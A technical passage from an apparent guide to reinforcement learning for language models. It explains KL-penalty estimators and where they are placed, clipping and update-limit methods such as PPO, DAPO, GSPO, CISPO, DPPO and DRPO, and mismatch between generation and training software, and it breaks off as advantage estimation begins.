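$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

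Each term in the sum compares two distributions over the next token, and going through the whole vocabulary gives its exact value. But the terms depend on the text so far, so the average over responses must still be estimated from samples. Most training code skips the exact comparison because it takes a lot of memory, and uses only the probabilities that the two policies give to the sampled token.

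### k1, k2 and k3

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post, describes three ways to turn those two probabilities into an estimate. Let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for the sampled token. Then

$$k_1 = -\log u, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log u)^2, \qquad k_3 = u - 1 - \log u$$

The KL divergence is defined as the average of k1 under the current policy, so k1 is an unbiased estimate. However, it is noisy, and it is negative whenever the reference gives the token a higher probability than the current policy does. k2 is never negative, but it is slightly biased. k3 adds $u - 1$ to k1. The average of $u$ under the current policy is $\sum \pi_\theta \cdot \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta = 1$, so the added term averages zero and k3 is also unbiased. k3 is never negative because $\log u \le u - 1$.

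Suppose the current policy gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B 0.2, while the reference gives each 0.5. Then $u$ is 0.625 if the policy samples A and 2.5 if it samples B.

| | If A is sampled | If B is sampled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 |
| k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |

The true divergence is 0.193, so k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is about 11% too low.

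Schulman compared the estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for k2 and k3. When it was 0.5, k2 was off by 25% on average, while k3 was unbiased and had the lowest noise. He concluded that k3 appears to be strictly better than k2. Kezhao Liu, Jason Klein Liu and colleagues (2025) object in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* that this holds only if the sampling distribution can produce everything the reference can. In their counterexample, k3 averages 0.19 when the true value is 0.69. A language model's output layer gives every token some probability, so the problem arises mainly when developers exclude unlikely tokens during sampling.

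An accurate KL estimate helps developers monitor training, since a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*. However, the penalty affects the policy only through its gradient, and an estimator that measures the divergence accurately can still produce the wrong gradient.

### Placing the estimate in the reward or the loss

A trainer can subtract $\beta$ times the estimate from the reward, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and treat it as a fixed number like the rest of the reward. It can instead add the estimate to the loss as a separate term and differentiate it, as DeepSeekMath, the paper that introduced GRPO, did. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) notes that InstructGPT was trained with k1 and that DeepSeekMath used k3.

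A change in the weights affects the average estimate in two ways. It changes the estimate for each response, and it changes how often the model samples each response. For any estimator $\hat k$, the gradient therefore has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\hat k\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \hat k\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat k\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\big]$$

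Placing the estimate in the loss produces only the first part, because automatic differentiation treats the sampled tokens as fixed, while placing it in the reward produces only the second. An unbiased estimator guarantees that the two parts add up to the right gradient, but not that either part is right alone. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) identifies the mistake of assuming that one part is enough in the pseudocode for GRPO and in the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct.

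In the two-token example, suppose that increasing a single weight raises the probability of A at the expense of B, so that $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ is 0.2 for A and −0.8 for B. The true gradient of the divergence is 0.222, which is positive, so a correct penalty lowers the weight and moves the policy back towards 50:50.

| Estimator and placement | Expected gradient of the penalty | In the example |
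|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | $\mathbb{E}[-\log u\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta]$ | 0.222 |
| k1 in the loss | $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log \pi_\theta]$ | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | $\mathbb{E}[-\log u\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta]$ | 0.222 |
| k3 in the reward | $\mathbb{E}[(u - 1 - \log u)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta]$ | −0.078 |
| k3 in the loss | $\mathbb{E}[(1 - u)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta]$ | 0.300 |

Putting k1 in the loss does not penalise divergence from the reference policy. The estimate is $\log \pi_\theta - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$, and differentiating it removes the reference term, which does not depend on the weights. The remaining term, $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, averages to zero for the same reason that a constant baseline's contribution to the gradient does, so raising $\beta$ only adds noise. k1 works in the reward because the gradient then omits only this term, which averages to zero.

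k2 is the reverse case, a biased estimate of the divergence with exactly the right gradient. Tang and Munos showed this in June 2025, and Kezhao Liu and colleagues proved it again that October, presenting the result as new.

k3 in the reward pushes this policy the wrong way. It penalises A by 0.095 and B by 0.584, so the policy learns to avoid B, even though the reference would choose B more often. (k1 would have given B a bonus of 0.916.) The property that makes k3 attractive as a measurement, that it is never negative, does the damage here.

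### Why k3 in the loss acts like a forward KL

The gradient of k3 in the loss simplifies once the term that averages to zero is gone:

$$-\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\right] = -\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

This is the gradient of the forward KL, although the papers that use it usually write the reverse KL in their objective. The two have different optima, as the A, B and C example in the previous section showed. Tang and Munos confirmed this in a simulation with 100 possible responses, where training with k3 in the loss converged to the forward-KL optimum.

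For whole responses, the loss matches the forward KL less closely. It sums the forward KLs at each token, but the preceding text comes from the current policy, whereas a true forward KL would use text from the reference. Tang and Munos conclude that the result isn't part of the gradient of any existing divergence between whole responses.

They also identify a problem with token-level losses that arises even when the gradient at each token is right. Suppose an opening word commits the model to a format in which the two policies disagree about every later token. When updating that word, a token-level loss counts only the disagreement over the word itself, while k1 in the reward also counts the disagreement that follows. So k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss are interchangeable when the code treats a response as one action, the case Kezhao Liu and colleagues analyse, but not when it applies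 k2 token by token.

Using k3 in the loss also changes how strongly the penalty pulls the policy toward the reference. The correct reverse KL gradient multiplies each token's $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ by $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, while k3 in the loss multiplies it by $1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$. If the current policy makes a token 100 times as likely as the reference does, these factors are 4.6 and 0.99, so k3 pulls the policy back much less strongly. If the policy makes the token 100 times less likely, the factors are −4.6 and −99. The policy rarely samples such a token, but when it does, k3 produces a very large update.

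Whether using the forward KL is a mistake depends partly on whether the developer intended it. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) treats the direction of the KL as a design choice, while Tang and Munos call the k3 loss a bug. A developer could reasonably prefer the forward KL, which removes inferior answers more slowly, but most developers who use it seem to do so by accident.

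### The experiments in *A Comedy of Estimators*

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested k1 and k3 in both placements. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 competition problems in the MATH training set, with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. Each update used five fresh responses per prompt and the RLOO baseline. They tested the models in-domain on two sets of mathematics problems and out-of-domain on college physics, chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark.

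| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Stable | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 | Partial or complete collapse at every β | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every tested value of $\beta$ except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, and the paper is inconsistent about 0.1. The stable Qwen runs performed like runs without a penalty, which is consistent with k1's expected gradient of zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that added noise caused the instability in the other runs. But the noise doesn't always cause instability. Kezhao Liu and colleagues found almost no difference between k1 in the loss and no penalty in a 200-step run on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at $\beta = 0.5$.

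Both stable settings scored higher at lower $\beta$, and k1 in the reward outperformed k3 in the loss on all tasks for both models. For Qwen at $\beta = 0.05$, its average relative gain was 19.06% out of domain and 6.21% in domain. Llama gained more in domain (15.94%) than out of domain (3.65%). The experiments therefore support using k1 in the reward, but give weaker evidence that it especially helps generalisation.

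An additional test on Qwen, at $\beta = 0.1$, put the KL estimate in both the reward and the loss, which restores the full gradient for either estimator. Although k3 is harmful in the reward alone, using it in both places gave the best out-of-domain results. k1 in the reward did best in domain, and all three settings with a correct gradient beat k3 in the loss alone. This is good evidence that the missing part of the gradient causes the problem, not k3 itself.

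It is harder to tell which feature of the gradient matters, because moving from k3 in the loss to k1 in the reward both changes the direction of the KL and brings in the effect on later tokens. Token-level k2 in the loss would separate the two, but Shah and colleagues did not include it. Kezhao Liu and colleagues compared k2 with k3 in the loss on their 1.5-billion-parameter model and found modest advantages for k2. The model trained with k2 stayed closer to the reference, and its rewards varied less.

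The same $\beta$ also does not produce the same pull towards the reference in every setting. Lower values of $\beta$ gave higher scores, so part of the gain could come from a weaker effective penalty. Tang and Munos avoided this problem by plotting reward against the divergence reached. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, using k3 in the loss and using the correct gradient gave similar curves. They attribute this to the forward and reverse KL being nearly equal while the policy remains close to the reference.

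The choice of gradient made a large difference when the policies started far apart. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimising the KL divergence on the smaller model's own responses. Using k3 in the loss barely reduced the divergence. A correct token-level gradient reduced it more, and gradients that included the effect on later tokens reduced it faster still. The same problem could appear in a long reinforcement learning run if the policy moves far enough from its reference, but they did not test this.

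Even a correctly implemented KL penalty is not always useful. When Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the inputs and outputs of code, the run with no penalty did best.

### Stale responses and the corrected k3

All these gradients assume that the current policy generated the responses. *A Comedy of Estimators*, by Shah and colleagues, also tests asynchronous training, where the responses come from older weights. The first experiments used Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle with a target number, with $\beta = 0.005$ and asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20 (roughly, how many updates old the weights may be). Training was stable with k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss, and unstable with no penalty or either of the other two settings. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH at level 10, and k1 in the reward again scored higher than k3 in the loss on every test.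 The reference penalty can therefore help stabilise training on stale data, even though limiting each update is not its main purpose.

None of the four settings has an unbiased gradient in this situation. When k1 is part of the reward, PPO's importance ratio applies to it automatically, which corrects for some of the staleness. The KL term in GRPO's loss has no such ratio. Zhang and colleagues identify this omission and multiply k3 by the token's importance ratio $\rho$:

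$$\rho\, k_3 = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}} - \rho + \rho \log \frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad \nabla_\theta(\rho\, k_3) = \rho \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$$

Besides accounting for old samples, the correction restores the part of the gradient that k3 in the loss leaves out. Because $\rho$ also depends on the weights, differentiating the product adds the missing term, and the ratio $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, which caused the enormous updates, cancels in the resulting gradient. On the first update of a batch $\rho$ is 1, and the expected gradient in the two-token example is the correct 0.222. If the code treats $\rho$ as a fixed number instead of differentiating through it, the gradient is still that of the forward KL.

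The corrected loss still works token by token, so it misses each token's effect on later tokens. An exact correction for a whole response would multiply the ratios of all its tokens, and Shah and colleagues warn that this product is very noisy for long responses. Zhang and colleagues report accuracy up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO's on AIME, but their method also changes the clipping and regularly updates the reference, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of the KL correction.

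DeepSeek, whose GRPO popularised k3 in the loss, has adopted the same correction. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) multiplies k3 by the importance ratio because the uncorrected term can put unbounded weights on unlikely tokens. According to the paper, the resulting noisy updates accumulate, degrade the model's samples and make training unstable. It also reports that the best penalty strength varies by domain, and that mathematics can benefit from a weak penalty or none.

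Kezhao Liu and colleagues report that NVIDIA's ProRL uses k2 in the loss, and that MiniMax-01 uses a penalty whose factor is $\pi_\theta - \pi_{\text{ref}}$, which always lies between −1 and 1. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) also uses k2, because the exponential in k3 becomes unstable when applied to a whole response. In *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025), Amini, Vieira and Cotterell reduce the noise by computing the exact divergence over the vocabulary at each position of a sampled response, and derive an unbiased gradient estimator from it.

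Prime-RL, the library that Shah and colleagues used for their asynchronous runs, seems to have removed its KL loss. They list settings for the libraries VeRL, OpenRLHF and SkyRL that put k1 in the reward. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, says that nearly every GRPO implementation still gets the gradient wrong. It recommends putting the penalty in the reward until libraries adopt the corrected k3, and recording the estimator and its placement with every run.

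## Clipping and other limits on the size of an update

When a trainer makes several updates from one batch, it weights each token's advantage $A_t$ by its importance ratio. This gives the surrogate objective

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\sum_t \rho_t A_t\right], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

At the start of a batch, the surrogate has the same gradient as the true objective, so a small enough step that improves one also improves the other. The surrogate becomes less accurate as the policy changes, and the gradient alone does not determine how large a step is safe.

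### The trust-region bound

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, answered this question with a lower bound on the new policy's performance:

$$J(\pi_\theta) \ge J(\pi_{\text{old}}) + L(\theta) - C \max_s D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big), \qquad C = \frac{4M\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $s$ is a state (for a language model, the prompt and the text so far), $M$ is the largest absolute value of the advantage, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With exact advantages, the two sides are equal before the policy changes, so any change that raises the right-hand side also raises the true objective. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the guarantee also holds when the two policies in the KL divergence are swapped.

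The guarantee is too conservative to use directly. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $M = 1$, $C$ is about 39,600, so a divergence of just 0.0001 incurs a penalty of almost 4 units of reward. TRPO therefore replaces the penalty with a cap on the average KL divergence, which allows larger steps, but the guarantee no longer holds.

Language models usually have no discounting, and at $\gamma = 1$ the constant $C$ is infinite. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, derive a version for responses of at most $T$ tokens. It uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, or the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other:

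$$J(\pi_\theta) - J(\pi_{\text{old}}) \ge \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{old}}}\left[r(y) \sum_t (\rho_t - 1)\right] - 2R\,T(T-1)\,D^2$$

$R$ is the largest reward in absolute value and $D$ is the largest total variation distance at any point in any text. The first term, the predicted gain, is at most $2RTD$, so the bound can guarantee an improvement only if $D$ is below $1/(T-1)$. For a 1,000-token response that is 0.001, whereas Qi and colleagues use thresholds of 0.15 and 0.2 in practice. They also prove a bound based on the average distance, which grows more slowly with length. Its error term is at least twice the largest possible gain, so it limits the harm an update can do but can't guarantee an improvement. Neither bound justifies the limits that people use, although the theory does give a reason to limit updates.

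### PPO's clipped objective

PPO replaces the bound with a rule for each sampled token:

$$L^{\text{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\right]$$

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest endpoint. Inside the interval it has no effect, and the gradient is $\rho_t A_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Outside, the result depends on the sign of the advantage. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the default in many implementations, the four cases are:

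| Advantage | Ratio | Value of the objective | Multiplier on $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | 0 |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The gradient is zero in the first and third rows, where the policy has already moved far in the direction the advantage favours. In the other two rows, the token's probability has moved the wrong way, and the minimum selects the unclipped term so that training can correct the move.

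In the last row, the size of the multiplier has no limit. If a token with a negative advantage has become 100 times as likely as it was, its multiplier is −100. The update correctly lowers the token's probability, but a single token can dominate the update. Lambert describes tapered off-policy REINFORCE, which limits the weight on a whole response to at most 1 when the reward is negative.

The weights are also odd when the advantage is positive. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) points out that a good token whose probability has lagged gets a small weight, while one whose probability has already risen gets a larger weight, which raises it further. This continues until the ratio reaches the upper limit.

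Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio farther outside the clipping interval, but it does not keep ratios inside it. Suppose two responses each have probability 0.5, and the trainer samples one of them with an advantage of 1. A large first step could raise its probability to 0.88 and its ratio to 1.76. Clipping does not prevent this, because the ratio was exactly 1 when the trainer computed the gradient. On the next update the gradient is zero, so the update does not bring the ratio back to the upper limit of 1.2. In a real network the ratio may even keep rising, because all tokens share the same weights and an update meant for one changes the probabilities of others.

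Clipping nevertheless worked well in the original PPO experiments. Schulman and colleagues compared it with KL penalties towards the previous policy on seven simulated robot tasks, with three runs per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best KL penalty averaged 0.74. Training with no limit averaged −0.39, which was below zero because of one very bad task. The policies were small networks that controlled continuous movements. Ratios behave differently in a language model, which chooses from a huge vocabulary where most tokens have tiny probabilities.

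### Large ratios and large changes

Qi and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tokens. One rises in probability from 0.0001 to 0.01, a ratio of 100, so PPO clips it. The other falls from 0.99 to 0.80, a ratio of 0.81, which PPO does not clip because it is just above the lower limit of 0.8. Yet the second token's probability changes by 0.19, and the first's by only about 0.01.

The total variation distance at one position equals half the average of $|\rho_t - 1|$ over tokens from the old policy. PPO in effect estimates this average from a single sampled token. The estimate is very noisy when some tokens have low probability, and such tokens are sampled often. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that 7.8% of sampled tokens in text from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base had a probability of 0.01 or less.

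Qi and colleagues tested whether this slows learning by removing the clip for tokens with a probability below 0.1. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model then learned considerably faster than with ordinary clipping. They also listed the tokens that GRPO clipped most often in a 4-billion-parameter model, and found many numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait" and "Since", which they regard as important for reasoning. The lists are weaker evidence because they also contain "the" and the comma, and don't show whether GRPO clips any of these tokens more often than their overall frequency would predict.

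### DAPO's higher upper limit

*DAPO* keeps PPO's clipping rule but raises the upper limit, typically from 1.2 to 1.28, and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. With the old limit, updates stop raising a token's probability once it has gone from 0.01 to 0.012 within a batch, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching its limit. The policy can therefore reinforce likely tokens more easily than it can learn rare ones. The difference between the two limits compounds over batches, so a token that starts at 0.01 and reaches its upper limit in each of ten batches ends at about 0.06 under the old limit and 0.12 under the new one.

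DAPO does not relax the lower limit because doing so could let the policy push the probabilities of some tokens to zero and stop sampling them. Experiments by Qi and colleagues partly support this. Removing only the lower limit for rare tokens gave the fastest early learning, but entropy then collapsed and performance fell. Removing only the upper limit kept entropy high but did not speed up learning much. Removing both worked best, which suggests that the balance between the two limits matters as much as the upper one.

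The higher limit still applies to the ratio, so the token whose probability goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 remains far outside it. Qi and colleagues also report that GRPO with the higher limit consistently produced excessive entropy in their five large experiments, which is the opposite of the problem DAPO set out to solve.

### GSPO's ratio for whole responses

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced, clips responses instead of tokens. Its ratio is the geometric mean of the token ratios:

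$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \rho_t\right)^{1/T}$$

Without the root, a few tokens could change the ratio drastically, and responses of different lengths would need different limits. If each of 100 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is 2.7, but $s$ is 1.01. GSPO's clipping range is therefore orders of magnitude narrower than GRPO's.

GSPO gives every token in a response the same factor $s$. *HISPO* (2026) and *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) both object that this makes it impossible to treat parts of a response differently. The objection is weaker when a single reward covers the whole response, because then GRPO also gives every token the same advantage. A more serious problem is that averaging hides local changes. In a 1,000-token response where one token has a ratio of 100 and the rest have ratios of 1, $s$ is only 1.005. When a response crosses the limit, GSPO discards the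 gradient of every token in it, including those that have hardly changed. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* adds that GSPO often needs tight limits to remain stable, which can slow learning.

The geometric mean is also not an exact importance weight, which would use the product itself, but this seems to matter little. When *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the factor $s$ from the gradient but kept the clipping, the training curves of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without $s$ mostly overlapped. This is expected if $s$ stays very close to 1, so GSPO's benefit probably comes from its rule for discarding responses.

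### CISPO's capped weights

*MiniMax-M1* (2025) takes the opposite approach and discards nothing. Its method, clipped importance sampling policy optimisation (CISPO), caps the weight on each token's gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta L^{\text{CISPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\, A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

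The code treats the capped ratio as a fixed number, so the gradient never disappears. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) still uses CISPO, with a lower bound of zero, so only the upper cap has any effect in practice. Lambert describes the method as accepting bias in exchange for lower variance, because capping a weight makes the estimate less noisy but no longer correct on average.

CISPO caps how much each token contributes to an update, but it no longer limits how far the policy can drift over several updates. With a cap of 3, a token with a positive advantage whose ratio has reached 100 is still pushed towards a higher probability with a weight of 3, and the weight would be the same at a ratio of 1,000.

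### DPPO's divergence mask

Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), the method that Qi and colleagues propose, keeps PPO's way of switching off gradients but changes the test. It removes a token's gradient when the update would move the token farther from the old policy and the distance between the two distributions already exceeds a threshold $\delta$. Storing the full distributions takes too much memory, so the simplest version, Binary-TV, looks only at the sampled token:

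$$D_t = \big|\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big|$$

$D_t$ is never larger than the true distance, but it can be much smaller. For example, it is zero if the sampled token's probability stays at 0.5 while two other tokens swap probabilities. A more detailed version also tracks the 20 most likely tokens, but it performed no better in a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

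For the two tokens from the earlier example, the methods multiply $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ by the following amounts:

| Method | Good token rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 | Bad token falls from 0.99 to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100 | −0.81 |
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0 | −0.81 |
| DAPO, limits 0.8 and 1.28 | 0 | −0.81 |
| CISPO, cap of 3 | 3 | −0.81 |
| DPPO, δ = 0.15 | 100 | 0 |

DPPO reverses PPO's decision on both tokens. However, it gives the rare token a weight of 100, and that token's probability could rise to 0.15 before the mask took effect. Qi and colleagues cap the weight at 5 in their large experiments, which makes the method something of a hybrid of DPPO and CISPO. In most of those experiments they also set $\delta$ to 0.2, so the mask would not block the fall from 0.99 to 0.80.

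Qi and colleagues trained on about 13,000 mathematics problems and compared DPPO with CISPO and with GRPO using DAPO's higher limit. The five set-ups included an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and several versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. DPPO learned faster and reached higher scores on AIME 2024 and 2025 in all five. CISPO collapsed on the 30-billion-parameter base model, and GRPO collapsed on the version already trained to reason. The results are presented as training curves, so DPPO's final lead is hard to state exactly.

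Exact scores are available for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with a learned reward model and tested on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. Its length-adjusted win rate was 59.4% before training, 77.1% after GRPO and 80.9% after DPPO. The GRPO and DPPO figures come from step 150, because later versions earned more reward but did worse on the benchmark.

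### Differences between generation and training software

Because of rounding and small differences in implementation, the generation and training software can give the same token different probabilities, which distorts ratios most when tokens are rare. Suppose the generation software gives a token a probability of 0.00010 and the training software gives it 0.00015. The ratio is 1.5 before any update, so PPO would ignore the token if its advantage were positive. A common token with probabilities of 0.900 and 0.903 has a ratio of only 1.003, although the gap between its probabilities is 60 times larger. Qi and colleagues found that in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, ratios varied wildly for rare tokens while the absolute differences in probability were much more stable.

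One type of remedy makes the two programs agree, either by using higher numerical precision or by matching the implementations exactly. In mixture-of-experts models, the two programs may also send the same token to different experts. Rollout router replay records the choices made during generation and repeats them in training. These methods address the cause of the disagreement, but high precision is slower and exact matching often ties developers to particular software.

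The other type of remedy leaves the mismatch in place and corrects for it with importance weights. The simplest correction multiplies each token's gradient by the full ratio between its training and generation probabilities. Truncated importance sampling caps that weight, as CISPO does. Masked importance sampling discards data whose ratio falls outside a range. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) tests a version that gives each response one weight and keeps or discards the whole response. It also tests a method that corrects for the mismatch with token weights and separately applies PPO's clip to the ratio between the current policy and a recent copy of it in the training software.

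Because of that combination, implementers have to choose which probabilities to clip relative to. Many open-source trainers recompute the old policy's probabilities in the training software and use those. This limits the change caused by updates but not the mismatch.

Qi and colleagues found that training can collapse when a method uses recomputed probabilities instead of those from the generation software. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO did so with the original probabilities, but with recomputed ones the mismatch grew and performance collapsed. A PPO-style method with recomputed probabilities also collapsed, as did plain importance weighting and CISPO. Using the original probabilities also avoids the recomputation, which they estimate takes about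 25% of the training compute.

The runs with truncation collapsed earlier than those without it. Qi and colleagues suspect that truncation mostly weakens the signal from rare tokens. These runs used one small model at a precision they chose to expose instability, and their large experiments used truncation without apparent harm.

They then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilise plain importance weighting, and found that it was enough to block updates on tokens with negative advantages whose probability had already fallen by 0.5 or more. These updates were at most 0.5% of the total. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. Most of the damage in this test therefore came from pushing down tokens that had been very likely. PPO's ratio test is slow to block such updates, for example when a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80.

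### Smooth penalties

PPO and DPPO both cut off a token's gradient abruptly at the boundary, and neither pulls the token back once it has gone past. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* describes a soft gate that gives full weight to tokens with a ratio of 1 and gradually less weight as the ratio moves away from 1. Simple policy optimisation (SPO) instead subtracts a penalty that grows with the square of $\rho_t - 1$. The resulting objective peaks exactly at PPO's limit, and the gradient reverses beyond it. But because the penalty depends on the ratio, rare tokens can receive very large weights.

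Divergence regularised policy optimisation (DRPO), which Yao and colleagues published in June 2026, multiplies SPO's penalty by the token's old probability:

$$L^{\text{DRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \rho_t A_t - \frac{|A_t|}{2\delta}\, \pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,(\rho_t - 1)^2\right]$$

If the token is moving away from the old policy, this multiplies its usual gradient by $1 - D_t/\delta$. With $\delta = 0.2$, a token that has moved by 0.1 gets half its usual gradient, one that has moved by 0.2 gets none, and one that has moved by 0.3 gets half in the opposite direction. If the token is moving back toward the old policy, the multiplier is $1 + D_t/\delta$.

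Yao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on DPPO, tested four models in six settings, two of them with low-precision arithmetic. DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in all six. GRPO and SPO often collapsed in the low-precision settings, where the mismatch is larger. Training with no limit did surprisingly well in some settings, but performance dropped in three of the six, with average accuracy falling from 0.25 to 0.17 on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. So an update limit isn't always necessary, and a bad one can be worse than none, but training without one is risky.

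The explanation for DRPO's success is less secure than the results. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the gain to the gradient that pulls tokens back across the boundary. However, they report using $\delta = 12.5$. Since a probability can't change by more than 1, the multiplier would always lie between 0.92 and 1.08, and by their own formula the gradient would never reverse. The 12.5 may instead be the coefficient on the penalty, in which case $\delta$ would be 0.04. The comparison with DPPO also depends on tuning. The main experiments fixed DPPO's threshold at 0.15, but in the setting with low precision throughout, 0.6 worked best and DPPO matched DRPO.

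### A KL penalty towards the rollout policy

A KL penalty towards the rollout policy is an older smooth limit on the size of an update. Yao and colleagues found that using this penalty in place of clipping did worse than DRPO in all six settings. The penalty may be more useful as an addition to clipping.

*Target Policy Optimization* trained small transformers to produce short sequences of tokens, with a reward only if the whole sequence was correct. GRPO used clipping, four passes over each batch and a KL penalty towards the rollout policy with $\beta = 0.04$. For sequences of seven tokens, its final error rate was 14.5% with the penalty and 66.6% without it, with clipping in both cases. For eight tokens, the rates were 27.6% and 92.5%, and for longer sequences GRPO without the penalty learned almost nothing.

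One reason may be that clipping has no effect on a token whose advantage is zero. In a related experiment with 32 responses per prompt, about 90% of the groups initially contained no correct response, so every response in them had an advantage of zero. Updates from the successful groups still changed the probabilities of responses in the failed groups, because all prompts share the same network. A KL penalty limits these changes. When the trainer left out groups with identical rewards, as DAPO does, it also removed their KL penalty, and the error rate rose from 6.3% to 29.7%.

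The networks had two layers and a vocabulary of two tokens, and the paper did not run the no-penalty test on language models. The penalty also did not make every amount of batch reuse safe. In the related experiment, GRPO's error rate was 4.3% with one pass over each batch, 37.6% with two, 6.3% with four and 1.1% with sixteen.

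## Advantage estimates in PPO, RLOO and GRPO

Every update rule in the previous section multiplies a token's gradient by an advantage, the reward minus a baseline. PPO predicts the baseline with a second neural network, whereas RLOO and GRPO calculate it from other responses to the same prompt. GRPO also divides the result by the group's standard deviation, which changes the objective that training maximises.

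### PPO's value model

PPO's value model, or critic, reads the prompt and the text so far and predicts the final reward. Let $V(s_t)$ be its prediction just before token $t$. If the only reward $r$ comes at the end and there is no discounting, each token's contribution is the change in the prediction:

$$\delta_t = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \delta_T = r - V(s_T)$$

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, combine these changes into an advantage. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the changes from token $t$ onwards, with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$ at each step:

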